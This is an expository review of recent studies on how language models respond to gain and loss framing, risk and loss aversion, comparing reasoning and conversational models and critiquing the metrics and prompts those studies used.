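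Models seem steadier when they are given evidence. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the same clinical trial abstracts and asked about a treatment in positive or negative terms, for example whether it works or does not work. Two answers to the same positive question agreed about the evidence 76.2% of the time, and answers to opposite questions agreed 72.0% of the time. The difference grew to about 8 points in four-turn conversations (78.4% against 70.7%). In those conversations the user also reported a friend's good or bad experience and pressed for a conclusion, so the larger effect may come from persuasion rather than wording alone.

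### How probability canonicalization works

Zhang and colleagues also tested a way to remove the effect, which they call probability canonicalization. It rewrites the probability in a standard form before the model gives its advice:

1. Find the stated chance and the outcome it refers to. In the startup example, this might be a 40% chance of no positive outcome.
2. Subtract it from 100% to get the chance of the opposite outcome, here 60%.
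3. Put both chances into one fixed sentence, with the favourable outcome first. It begins "The probability that it will lead to a positive outcome is 60%" and then gives the 40% chance that it will not.
4. Replace the user's original statement with this sentence, leave the rest of the message alone, and ask for advice as before.

A user who started with the 60% figure and one who started with the 40% figure now send the model the same text. In the three-model test, the share of recommendations that changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the rate at which repeated answers to a single wording disagreed. The average difference in rated risk also disappeared.

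This result is almost guaranteed, because a model's responses to two identical prompts can differ only through random variation. The method removes the difference in wording before the prompt reaches the model, but it does not make the model less sensitive to wording. By contrast, the information cards in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment added facts but kept the original wording, and in most models they did not reliably remove the gap.

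Asking models to correct for the wording was less effective. Models told to work out both probabilities and ignore the positive or negative phrasing still changed their recommendations in 22.8% of cases. Hwang and colleagues found that similar simple instructions didn't help with their reworded stories. That problem is harder because a value-laden story has no standard form to convert it into.

Canonicalization would also be harder to apply outside the experiment. The researchers inserted the probability into a marked slot, so it was easy to find. A real user might write that most patients do well, or list three possible outcomes, and a system would have to interpret this correctly before rewriting it. Consistent advice can still be bad, and the study didn't measure whether the advice improved.

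### A changed recommendation and a changed gamble

In Payne's gambles every option has the same average payoff in points, so switching between them makes no difference on average. With a real treatment or investment, one course may be much better for the person than the other, so a changed recommendation matters more, even when it only moves from "uncertain" to "no". A user who might have consulted a doctor or lawyer after an uncertain answer may treat a "no" as final. Human raters also judged the answers to loss wording to be more directive than those to gain wording (3.55 versus 3.23 on a five-point scale).

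The user usually supplies the wording, so someone already worried about failure will tend to describe the chance of failure, receive more discouraging advice, and perhaps take it as an independent opinion.

A seller could also influence the model's advice by choosing which figure to give a customer, who then repeats it to the model. Loss wording raised the risk rating most when success was least likely, by 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success compared with 0.11 at 80%. Sellers of poor investments would therefore gain most from quoting a "20% chance of success" instead of an 80% chance of failure. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people would follow the advice, so the size of that gain is unknown.

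## Reasoning models compared with conversational models

Chandramouli and Gernand excluded reasoning models because they considered them largely insensitive to framing. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same choices, built from three pairs of gambles.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoff, A / B |
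|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 / 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 / 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 / 0.80 |

In the loss version of each pair, the player loses these amounts instead of winning them. Ge and colleagues also swapped the order of the options, replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs in some questions, and asked for either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. Each model answered 324 questions ten times each at temperature 1, while each person answered six questions.

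The study compares every model with the human answers and with an imaginary player who always picks the option with the better average payoff.

### Two clusters

Three of the frontier models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are reasoning models. Their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of the payoff maximiser. The choices of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the study classes as conversational, correlated at below 0.5 with the maximiser's. Models in the same cluster correlated above 0.8, while those in different clusters mostly correlated at about 0.6 or less.

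Neither cluster chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42, and the reasoning models resembled people less than the conversational models did. People's choices correlated only weakly with the payoff maximiser's (0.14), probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles that lead people to depart from maximising payoff.

The split remained when the opening words of the prompt changed. But it rests on only three pairs, and in the first pair the better option is better by only 0.36. A model that ignores this difference gives up almost nothing, yet it departs from the payoff maximiser as much as a model that gives up 500 in the second pair.

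Some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, can run with or without reasoning, so the same model can belong to either category depending on its settings.

### What the frame-consistency formula measures

According to Ge and colleagues, gain or loss framing strongly affected the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models. They measure this with frame consistency:

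1 − (1/|X|) Σ |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p(gain) is the share of runs in which the model picks a particular option when the amounts are gains, and p(loss) is the share in which it picks the same option when they are losses. The sum runs over all |X| contexts.

Suppose a model takes the certain 3,500 in 9 of 10 runs when it is a gain and in 8 of 10 runs when it is a loss. The difference is |0.9 − (1 − 0.8)| = 0.7, so its consistency on this pair is 0.3. The payoff maximiser never takes the sure gain and always takes the sure loss, because losing 3,500 is better than losing an average of 4,000. Its difference is |0 − (1 − 1)| = 0, so its consistency is 1.

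The formula therefore gives a high score to a model that reverses its choice when gains become losses. This tests the reflection effect rather than the effect of a change in wording, so a model can score low without violating description invariance. Someone who prefers certainty for both gains and losses would also score low.

But people who show a strong reflection effect get a high score. In Kahneman and Tversky's similar problem, 80% took a sure gain of 3,000, and 92% gambled rather than take a sure loss of 3,000. Their consistency is 1 − |0.80 − 0.92| = 0.88, even though the majority chose differently from a payoff maximiser both times. Choosing at random scores even higher, because shares of one half in both versions give a consistency of exactly 1.

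This matters for the study's most surprising result, that people were much less sensitive to framing than the conversational models. People's answers were more evenly split than the models', and a group whose shares are near one half can't score badly on this formula. So the result doesn't show that people would be less swayed than a conversational model when the same options are only reworded, as in the disease problem.

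Option order strongly influenced the conversational models' choices, which may also have lowered their scores. A model that always picks the first option will choose the same gamble for gains and for losses. If each order is scored separately, its frame consistency is 0, even though its choices don't depend on whether the outcomes are gains or losses.

### Why loss-only gambles can't reveal λ

Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the choices. This requires a value for loss aversion, λ, and another for decisiveness, β, which describes how reliably someone picks the option they value more. When β is near 0 the choice is a coin toss, and when β is very high even a tiny difference in value settles it. If u is the value of an option after probability weighting, the chance of choosing A is

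P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

When every outcome is a loss or zero, λ is a common factor in u, so P(A) depends on β and λ only through their product.

In the loss version of the second pair, if value is proportional to money and probabilities are taken at face value, the sure loss is worth −3,500λ and the gamble −4,000λ, a difference of 500λ in favour of the sure loss. The chance of taking the sure loss is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, both when λ = 2 and β = 0.001 and when λ = 1 and β = 0.002, so the data can't distinguish a loss-averse, careless chooser from a more careful one who weighs gains and losses equally.

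Adding gain-only gambles solves this only if choices are equally noisy for gains and for losses. The gain-only gambles then give β, the loss-only gambles give βλ, and dividing the second by the first gives λ. A mixed gamble doesn't need this assumption, because λ multiplies the loss but not the gain. A person with the same simple preferences is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an even chance of winning G or losing L when G = λL, whatever the value of β.

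Ge and colleagues used no mixed gambles. In their main analysis, they drop λ, fit separate values of decisiveness for gains and losses, β_gain and β_loss, and use the ratio β_loss/β_gain as a rough proxy for loss aversion. For gambles that are all gains or all losses, this is algebraically the same as the model with λ, with β_gain in place of β and β_loss in place of βλ. The new labels are a more accurate description of what can be estimated from the data, but the change doesn't recover λ.

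GPT-4.1's ratio, for example, was about 0.00005 (0.01/205) when the odds were stated and 3,900 (39/0.01) when it saw lists of past payoffs. Neither is a believable weight for losses. The first shows only that GPT-4.1 chose almost at random between losses when it was given the odds.

The other fitted values are also fragile. The exponent that sets the curvature of GPT-5.1's value curve is 0.87 in the main results, but its 95% interval in the appendix is 1.28 to 1.35. The estimate falls outside its own interval, which suggests that very different curves fit these few choices about equally well. Ge and colleagues advise using the fits only for broad comparisons.

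### Which part of training makes the difference

Frontier models differ in too many ways for a comparison among them to explain the two clusters, so Ge and colleagues also compared related open models. The table shows fitted decisiveness for gains and losses. The fit allowed values from 0.01 to 1,000.

| Model | Stated odds, gains / losses | Lists of payoffs, gains / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 2.45 |
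| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 / 403 | 7 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 / 0.01 | 17 / 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 / 1,000 | 668 / 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |

When the odds were stated, the mathematics or thinking version of each model was much more decisive than the conversational version, and its choices were closer to the payoff maximiser's. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference.

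Intermediate versions of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, are also available, so its choices can be compared across training stages. When the odds were stated, the 7B Think model's decisiveness was already very high (1,000 for gains and 509 for losses) after the first stage of finetuning, in which it learned from example answers. Two later stages, one based on preferred answers and one on reinforcement learning, changed little. When the model was given lists of payoffs instead, its decisiveness for gains rose from about 22 to 1,000 at the preference stage, so the later training may matter more when the model has to work out the odds itself.

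The 7B Instruct model started from the same first-stage Think model, but after its own first stage its decisiveness was only 309 for gains and 130 for losses. Earlier reasoning training is therefore not enough to ensure high decisiveness. The later finetuning may have undone the effect of that training, or the effect may depend on the model writing out a calculation before it answers. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

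### When the model has to infer the odds

Most of the 324 questions listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble instead of giving the odds. On these questions, all the frontier models chose more like people and less like a payoff maximiser than on questions that gave the odds. The change was modest for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. People themselves came closer to maximising payoffs when they saw lists.

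The open reasoning models also moved away from payoff maximisation, most of them sharply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost nearly all its decisiveness, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-7B-Think kept most of theirs. The frontier conversational models chose better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so list length doesn't seem to be the problem. They may have been bad at estimating an average from a list, which has nothing to do with attitudes to risk.

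Random variation in the lists complicates the comparison. In the first pair the true averages differ by only 0.36, but the difference between two averages over 100 draws typically varies by about 6.5. The option that is worse in the long run will therefore often have the higher average in a list, so what counts as a mistake depends on whether the payoff maximiser is assumed to use the list or the hidden odds.

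An agent might face a similar task when it reads a record of past returns. But this experiment can't show whether a bias persists over many steps, because the models made one choice and never saw the result.

Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the payoff maximiser, but asking for a mathematical explanation often worked less well. The prompt asks for the letter of the chosen option plus an explanation, so a conversational model may choose first and calculate afterwards, when the calculation can no longer affect its choice. Ge and colleagues didn't test whether asking for the explanation first would change this.

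### More advanced models with more human preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite. They tested 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, none of them a reasoning model. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, losses and delay. Ten tested beliefs, such as whether a model ignores sample size or expects a run of heads to end. Each model answered each question 100 times.

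On the preference questions, newer large models were 23 percentage points less likely than older ones to give the answer Bini and colleagues class as rational, and 27 points more likely to give the usual human answer. On the belief questions, the newer models were 41 points more likely to give the rational answer. Within a generation, larger models differed from smaller ones in the same directions, but their increase in human-like preferences was not statistically significant.

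The table shows the four large, newer models. The first two columns give the number of questions on which a clear majority of answers were of the kind named in the heading. The last column shows how often the model reversed its choice on Kahneman and Tversky's money problem, in which both wordings lead to the same final amounts.

| Model | Human-like, of 6 preference questions | Rational, of 10 belief questions | Reversed on the money problem |
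|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 | 0% |

The money problem is a true test of framing, unlike Ge and colleagues' gambles. GPT-3's choices differed only slightly between the problem's two versions. Three of the newer models reversed their choice every time, even though both versions appeared in the same prompt. But these models may have learned the human answers from their training data.

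The scoring may also exaggerate the trend. On the money problem, the answer classed as rational is to take the sure amount, option B, both times. An older model that always answered B regardless of the question would be scored as perfectly rational, and a newer version without that bias would seem less rational. A model that gambled both times would be just as consistent, but Bini and colleagues count that answer as neither rational nor human-like.

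The comparison by size is also uncertain. Several parameter counts are unofficial estimates, and the study treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4 even though GPT-4o scores higher on the general knowledge test that the study lists (88.7 against 86.5).

Bini and colleagues conjecture that preferences became more human-like because developers increasingly train models on human feedback, and that answers about beliefs improved because of more data and computing power. Their experiment doesn't vary the training, so it doesn't test either explanation.

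The researchers also tried to correct the biases with instructions. Telling a model to think as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by about 4 percentage points. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility gave no further improvement. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, lowered that share by about 29 percentage points on the three questions tested.

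The answer format may explain why the procedure didn't help. It put the choice before the explanation and allowed no other text, so a conversational model couldn't work through the four steps in writing before choosing. A reasoning model could have done the calculation first.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Both results can be true, because Bini and colleagues compare conversational models with older or smaller ones, while Ge and colleagues compare conversational models with reasoning models. Models' preferences might have become more human-like until 2024 and then less so once developers trained models to reason. Neither study tests this, since Bini and colleagues had no reasoning models.

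Ge and colleagues find a trend similar to Bini and colleagues'. Larger open models tended to choose more like people, and also more like the payoff maximiser, than smaller ones did. A model can move closer to both standards because they are almost uncorrelated on these gambles.

The studies also define rationality differently. Bini and colleagues use expected utility theory, which allows a person to dislike risk as long as their choices depend on final wealth. Ge and colleagues count a choice as rational only if it has the highest average payoff. Someone who prefers 3,500 for certain to an 80% chance of 5,000 can be rational by the first standard but not by the second.

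More importantly, each of Ge and colleagues' pairs has one option with a better average, whereas the averages are equal in the disease problem and the money problem. Calculating the averages doesn't settle the choice in those two problems, so even a perfect payoff maximiser could choose based on the wording. Ge and colleagues' results therefore don't show that reasoning models would be unaffected by the wording of the disease problem. In Payne's stories, where the averages were also equal, even the reasoning models changed their choices with the situation.

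### Problems that a calculation doesn't settle

Other studies switch reasoning on and off in the same model, which is a cleaner comparison. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models followed the basic axioms of expected utility theory more often with reasoning on. In that setting, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, almost always chose the option with the higher average payoff when offered a gamble or a sure amount.

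But the same model strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one. People also show this preference, called ambiguity aversion, and the four large models in Bini and colleagues' study showed it in every run. When the odds are unknown, a model has to assume them before it can calculate the average payoff.

The prompt could also override Qwen3-4B's calculations. The model stopped gambling altogether when Tak and colleagues prompted it to simulate even mild fear, so someone who controls the prompt could still influence a model that calculates well.

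Management decisions often have no payoff to calculate. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) used 30 management scenarios to test six biases, including framing. He ran GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking on and off, and compared DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models with related conversational models. The models answered on a 7-point or 11-point scale, and he measured how far a biasing detail moved the answer, as a fraction of the scale.

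The reasoning models were no less biased than the conversational models. Across all six biases, their answers moved by 0.031 more, with a confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Longer thinking didn't reliably reduce bias, but the test of this was limited because GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens of thinking whatever limit Kraishan set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620.

On Kraishan's five framing scenarios, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction to the usual human effect, by about a third of the scale on average. They included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which had been insensitive to gains and losses in Ge and colleagues' gambles. Kraishan suggests that training may have overcorrected the human bias, but he had no human participants, so he couldn't confirm that these scenarios produce the usual effect in people.

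Together with the results on stated odds, this suggests that reasoning helps most when the model can calculate which option is better. It is weaker evidence about framing in particular, because there are only five scenarios and the comparison between reasoning and conversational models combines all six biases.

### Tests of newer models

No one appears to have published a test that describes the same outcomes as gains and as losses to a flagship model released in 2026. The newest models that Bini and colleagues tested date from 2024, and the newest that Chandramouli and Gernand tested date from 2025. Zhang and colleagues included GPT-5 in their test of advice, and Kraishan's panel included GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from late 2025.

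Research on more recent models has mostly measured their willingness to take risks. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took a gamble in 94.3 to 99.9% of trials when its average payoff was higher than that of the sure option, and in 0.2 to 10.0% when it was lower. When the averages were equal, the models in the study tended to prefer the sure option. A change of wording could affect choices most when the averages are equal.

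Not all of the newest models maximise payoffs. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro were close to risk-neutral and treated most scenarios as purely numerical, even when legal or moral constraints applied. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and its choices depended more on the subject of the scenario. It seemed to respond to moral constraints and to what was at stake, which is different from responding to wording.

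Models can also take very different amounts of risk in a game. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) had six models play poker against each other. GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 8%, yet both won more than half of the hands they entered. So Gemini 3.1 Pro must have folded far more often before committing any money.

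## How much models weigh losses over gains

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) measures loss aversion (λ) with six mixed gambles, each a coin toss that the model accepts or rejects. Every toss pays $6 on tails. Heads costs $2 in the first gamble, $3 in the second, and so on up to $7.

Their formula divides the $6 gain by the smallest loss the model rejected and by the largest loss it accepted, then averages the two results. If a model accepts the toss that could cost $4 and rejects the one that could cost $5, then

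λ = (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = (1.20 + 1.50) / 2 = 1.35

Because the losses rise in whole dollars, only a few scores are possible for a single run:

| Largest loss accepted | Smallest loss rejected | λ |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $3 | 2.50 |
| $3 | $4 | 1.75 |
| $4 | $5 | 1.35 |
| $5 | $6 | 1.10 |
| $6 | $7 | 0.93 |

A score of exactly 1 isn't possible because Yechiam and Tarabeih didn't allow a neutral answer. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally has no preference about a toss that wins or loses $6, but rejecting it gives a score of 1.10 and accepting it gives 0.93. Rejecting exactly fair bets doesn't lower the expected payoff, so a model that maximises payoff and rejects them should average about 1.1.

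The formula also assumes that value is proportional to money and weights both outcomes equally. Under these assumptions, the students in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment had a λ of about 2.0, which is a better comparison than the fitted estimate of 2.25.

### The disputed human figure

Whether a model's loss aversion looks human depends on which human estimate it is compared with. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite three meta-analyses. Brown and colleagues (2024) found an average λ of 1.96 across 150 studies, while Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2024) found 1.31 across 17. Yechiam and Zeif (2025) re-analysed Brown and colleagues' data and found a λ of 1.07, not significantly different from 1, for gambles that had gains and losses of equal size and appeared in no particular order.

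Yechiam co-wrote the paper with the lowest figure, so he isn't neutral in this dispute. Still, the gap between 1.96 and 1.07 in overlapping data suggests that the design of the gambles strongly affects the estimate. Yechiam and Tarabeih present their coin tosses in order from the smallest loss to the largest, so even 1.07 is an imperfect benchmark for the models they tested.

GPT-4o scored 1.09 on these tosses when given no other text. That is close to the human estimate of 1.07, but the model shows almost none of the human bias if the estimate of 1.96 is used instead.

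In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, Yee and Sharma (2026) avoid the dispute by using an older benchmark of 2.25, with a range of 2.0 to 2.5 that excludes all three averages. Their conclusion that models are less loss-averse than people depends partly on this choice. They also attribute the 2.25 to 300 participants, but it came from 25 graduate students.

### Estimates without a persona or a paper

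Researchers have tried to fit prospect theory to language models since at least 2024. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked models what sure amounts they considered equal to various gambles. GPT-4 avoided risk when facing losses, whereas people usually seek it. Jia and colleagues (2024), whose work Tak and colleagues cite, also tried to measure models' attitudes to risk and delay.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* has the widest set of recent estimates. Nine models chose between £0 for certain and an even chance of winning one amount or losing another, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. Each model had 30 simulated participants, who each faced 30 gambles. The last column of the table shows the gain needed to make up for a £1 loss, calculated from the fitted curves.

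| Model | λ | Gain that offsets a £1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £2.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £1.20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £1.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £1.12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £1.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £1.14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £1.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | £0.63 |

The two columns differ because λ compares values, not amounts of money. Gemini 3 Flash has a λ of only 1.04, but its value curve is strongly bent, with an exponent of about 0.34. A gain of £1.14 is therefore worth only 4% more to the model than a gain of £1, so it takes a gain of £1.14 to offset a £1 loss.

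Seven of the nine models have a λ between 1.03 and 1.19. The other two, at the extremes, are the hardest to interpret. Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble in 31.9% of trials where the gamble had the higher average payoff and in 22.8% of trials where it had the lower one, so the model barely responded to the amounts. Prospect theory predicted its choices worse than assuming it gambled at its overall rate in every trial. GPT-4o-mini took the gamble in more than half of the trials even when the gamble's average payoff was lower than the sure amount.

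The meaning of Llama 4 Maverick's λ also depends on the size of the stakes, because its curve has different exponents for gains and losses. According to the fit, a gain must be almost three times as large as a £1 loss to offset it, but only about 1.3 times as large as a £12 loss.

The same problem affects a higher estimate in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports a λ of 1.54 for a Qwen model and concludes that the model needs a gain about 1.5 times as large as the loss. This is true only for losses of about one unit, because the fitted exponent is 1.06 for gains and 0.93 for losses. If these exponents also apply to mixed gambles, then before any weighting of probabilities the model would need a gain of only about 86 to offset a loss of 100, which would make it gain-seeking rather than loss-averse at that size.

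For most of the nine models, λ may be slightly above 1 largely because of how they treat fair bets. In a second experiment in the affect study, models decided whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise by one percentage or fall by another. When GPT-5 nano judged each stock separately, it never bought one whose possible gain equalled its possible loss. Otherwise, it almost always bought when the average return was positive and declined when it was negative. The fitted λ was 1.106, but any value slightly above 1 would have predicted the same choices. A payoff maximiser gets a λ of 1.10 on Yechiam and Tarabeih's coin tosses because of the same ambiguity.

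Refusing a fair bet could reflect mild loss aversion or a general preference for certainty. The second explanation is at least as likely, because when a sure option and a gamble had the same average payoff, most of the nine models preferred the sure option across all types of gamble, including those without losses.

Tak and colleagues used a method that doesn't depend on a single switching point. They offered Qwen3 models many coin tosses with different gains G and losses L, and fitted the chance of acceptance with

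P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β_G G + β_L L)))

The ratio −β_L/β_G is how much the possible gain must rise to offset each extra dollar of possible loss. It equals λ if value is proportional to money. With reasoning on and no emotional prompt, λ was about 1, which fits the same models' tendency to choose the higher average payoff.

### Feelings about losses and choices between them

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, nine models rated how wins and losses would feel, one at a time, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Eight of them had a stronger fitted rating for a £1 gain than for a £1 loss. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 or more at the top of the scale, but equal losses only about halfway to the bottom. People in a similar experiment had rated gains and losses about equally strongly.

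In an earlier experiment with slightly different prompts, a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions showed the same tilt towards gains, so training chatbots to sound cheerful is unlikely to be the whole cause. The paper suggests that the tilt may come from human language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones, but this explanation is untested.

The preference for gains mostly disappeared when the models chose between gambles. This may be partly because choosing requires comparing outcomes, whereas the models had rated each outcome separately. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, GPT-5 nano rated gains and losses equally strongly, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses more strongly than gains. Asking a model how it would feel about losing money is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will take a bet.

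### Personas

Yee and Sharma wanted to simulate investors with a chosen level of loss aversion. They gave four models a persona and asked them whether to accept a bet with an even chance of winning some amount or losing $100. The rational persona was an analytical investor who decides by average payoffs, and the loss-averse persona was one who protects capital and finds losses particularly painful.

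| Model | λ, rational persona | λ, loss-averse persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.18 | 2.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.12 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 2.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.46 | 2.10 |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 1.12 to 3.00, applies only to GPT-4o-mini. The total of 24,000 responses covers eight biases, six personas and a fifth model that Yee and Sharma excluded, but each λ in the table comes from only about 100 simulated investors.

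The persona in the first column told the models to decide by average payoffs, so the low values partly reflect that instruction. Yee and Sharma call this column the baseline and conclude that models are naturally more rational than people, but a real baseline would have no persona. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.90 is surprising because it is close to the human average in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, despite the instruction. The same model behaved almost like a payoff maximiser in Ge and colleagues' study, but none of the gambles there combined possible gains with possible losses.

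The second column shows how easily a prompt can change a model's choices. With a λ of 3 and value proportional to money, a model would turn down a coin toss that wins $290 or loses $100, even though the bet earns $95 on average. Someone who could add a sentence about painful losses to an investment agent's instructions might make it miss many good bets. Yee and Sharma tested only single answers, so their results don't show whether the effect would last through a series of trades.

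It also isn't clear that the persona created a general aversion to losses, because a model can reject gambles like a very loss-averse person and still trade in the opposite way. Yee and Sharma measured the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. They divided the chance of selling a winner by the chance of selling a loser, and took 1.60 as the human ratio. With a biased persona, GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose only from 0.06 to 0.21, so it was still much more likely to sell losers than winners.

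Yee and Sharma point to a positive correlation (0.42) between λ and the disposition ratio as evidence of a shared underlying trait. But they calculated it across all the personas, and a persona that emphasises protecting capital could affect both measures even if no stable trait underlies them.

They also tried to distinguish reasoning from acting out a stereotype by using scenarios in which the stereotypical answer is wrong. The models passed 79 to 88% of those on loss aversion. But the one example printed in the appendix is faulty. It describes a toss that wins $150 or loses $100, then treats "certain $100 or risk for $150" as equivalent. Only the second version offers a sure gain, so a model that answered the two differently could be reasoning correctly.

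### Fear

Experiments have linked fear to a higher λ in people. Tak and colleagues tried to reproduce this in Qwen3-4B, either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with fear to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

With fear in the prompt, the model rejected every mixed gamble, just as it had rejected gambles for gains. This effect is too strong to measure, because a model that won't risk $10 for any prize on offer has a λ above the largest ratio tested, and the data don't show how far above. Tak and colleagues drew the line for this condition just above that ratio as a placeholder.

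Changing the activations had a milder effect. The model now required a fixed extra gain before it would accept any possible loss, which Tak and colleagues call an "entry fee". In a made-up example with a fee of $5 and a λ of 1, the model would require a gain of $6 to risk $1 and a gain of $105 to risk $100. The coin-toss formula, which divides the gain by the loss, would give a λ of 6 in the first case and 1.05 in the second.

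Tak and colleagues interpret the entry fee as consistent with greater sensitivity to losses, but it could equally reflect a reluctance to gamble at all. Researchers could distinguish the two by adding a fixed sum to every outcome so that none is a loss, as Tversky and Kahneman did in 1992, and checking whether the model still requires the fee.

### Copying a crowd's choices

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether models pick up loss aversion from descriptions of people. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about an invented experiment with the six coin tosses, then asked the models to accept or reject each toss themselves. One version described loss-averse people, most of whom rejected the toss that could win $6 or lose $4. The other described gain-seeking people, most of whom accepted even the toss that could win or lose $6. They did 100 separate runs for each combination of model, group of people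 and sample size.

| Crowd described | GPT-4o, 10,583 people | GPT-4o, 43 people | Qwen, 10,583 people | Qwen, 43 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Qwen's scores nearly match the crowd's. In the loss-averse version, half the people accepted the $3 loss and most rejected the $4 loss. A model that did the same would score 1.75. In the gain-seeking version, most accepted the $6 loss and rejected the $7 loss, which gives a score of 0.93. Qwen could have produced these results by repeating the majority's answer to each toss. Testing it on tosses with new amounts would have shown whether it had learned a weight for losses or only those answers.

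GPT-4o's choices changed less. They changed most when the toss could win $6 or lose $5, where refusing gives up $0.50 on average. Yechiam and Tarabeih had expected the most copying when the toss could win or lose $6, where refusing gives up nothing on average. They suggest that GPT-4o was already slightly averse to losses. If it already tended to refuse the fair bet, the loss-averse crowd could not make it refuse much more often.

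The size of the crowd made no significant difference, even though the prompt described the 43-person experiment as "very small". With 43 people, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so it can't reliably show what most people would do. With 10,583 people, the margin is about one point. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copied the behaviour without accounting for the statistics.

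That criticism assumes that the models used the experiment as evidence, in which case they should have given the small experiment less weight. But if they took the description as a hint about how to answer, the sample size wouldn't matter. A model asked for its own choice has no obvious reason to follow the participants in either experiment, and the prompt doesn't explain why it mentions them.

### Two invented currencies

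Two earlier experiments in the same paper tested copying without losses. The models read about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. In the first experiment, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, so they seemed to like Tenits for their own sake. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

When the sure amount was 10, 37.5% of the runs followed the human preference, taking the sure option only if it was in the favoured currency. When the sure amount was 5, so that taking it meant giving up half the gamble's average payout, 17.0% still did so.

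In the second experiment, people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would make the same choice, so the choice doesn't show a preference for Tenits. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as in the first experiment, and in its explanations GPT-4o always inferred that people preferred them. Yechiam and Tarabeih describe this as copying without understanding.

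The prompt weakens that conclusion, because in both experiments the examples followed a statement that people "tend to treat them differently". A reader who believed this would expect the examples to show which currency people favoured. GPT-4o's inference doesn't follow from the choices alone, but the prompt encouraged it.

### Reading papers about loss aversion

In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih began each run with the title and abstract of one of the three meta-analyses, except in a control group that had no paper. The coin tosses followed, with losses now going up to $10. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 in the control group, 1.79 after Brown and colleagues' abstract, which reports strong human loss aversion, and 1.04 after Yechiam and Zeif's, which reports almost none.

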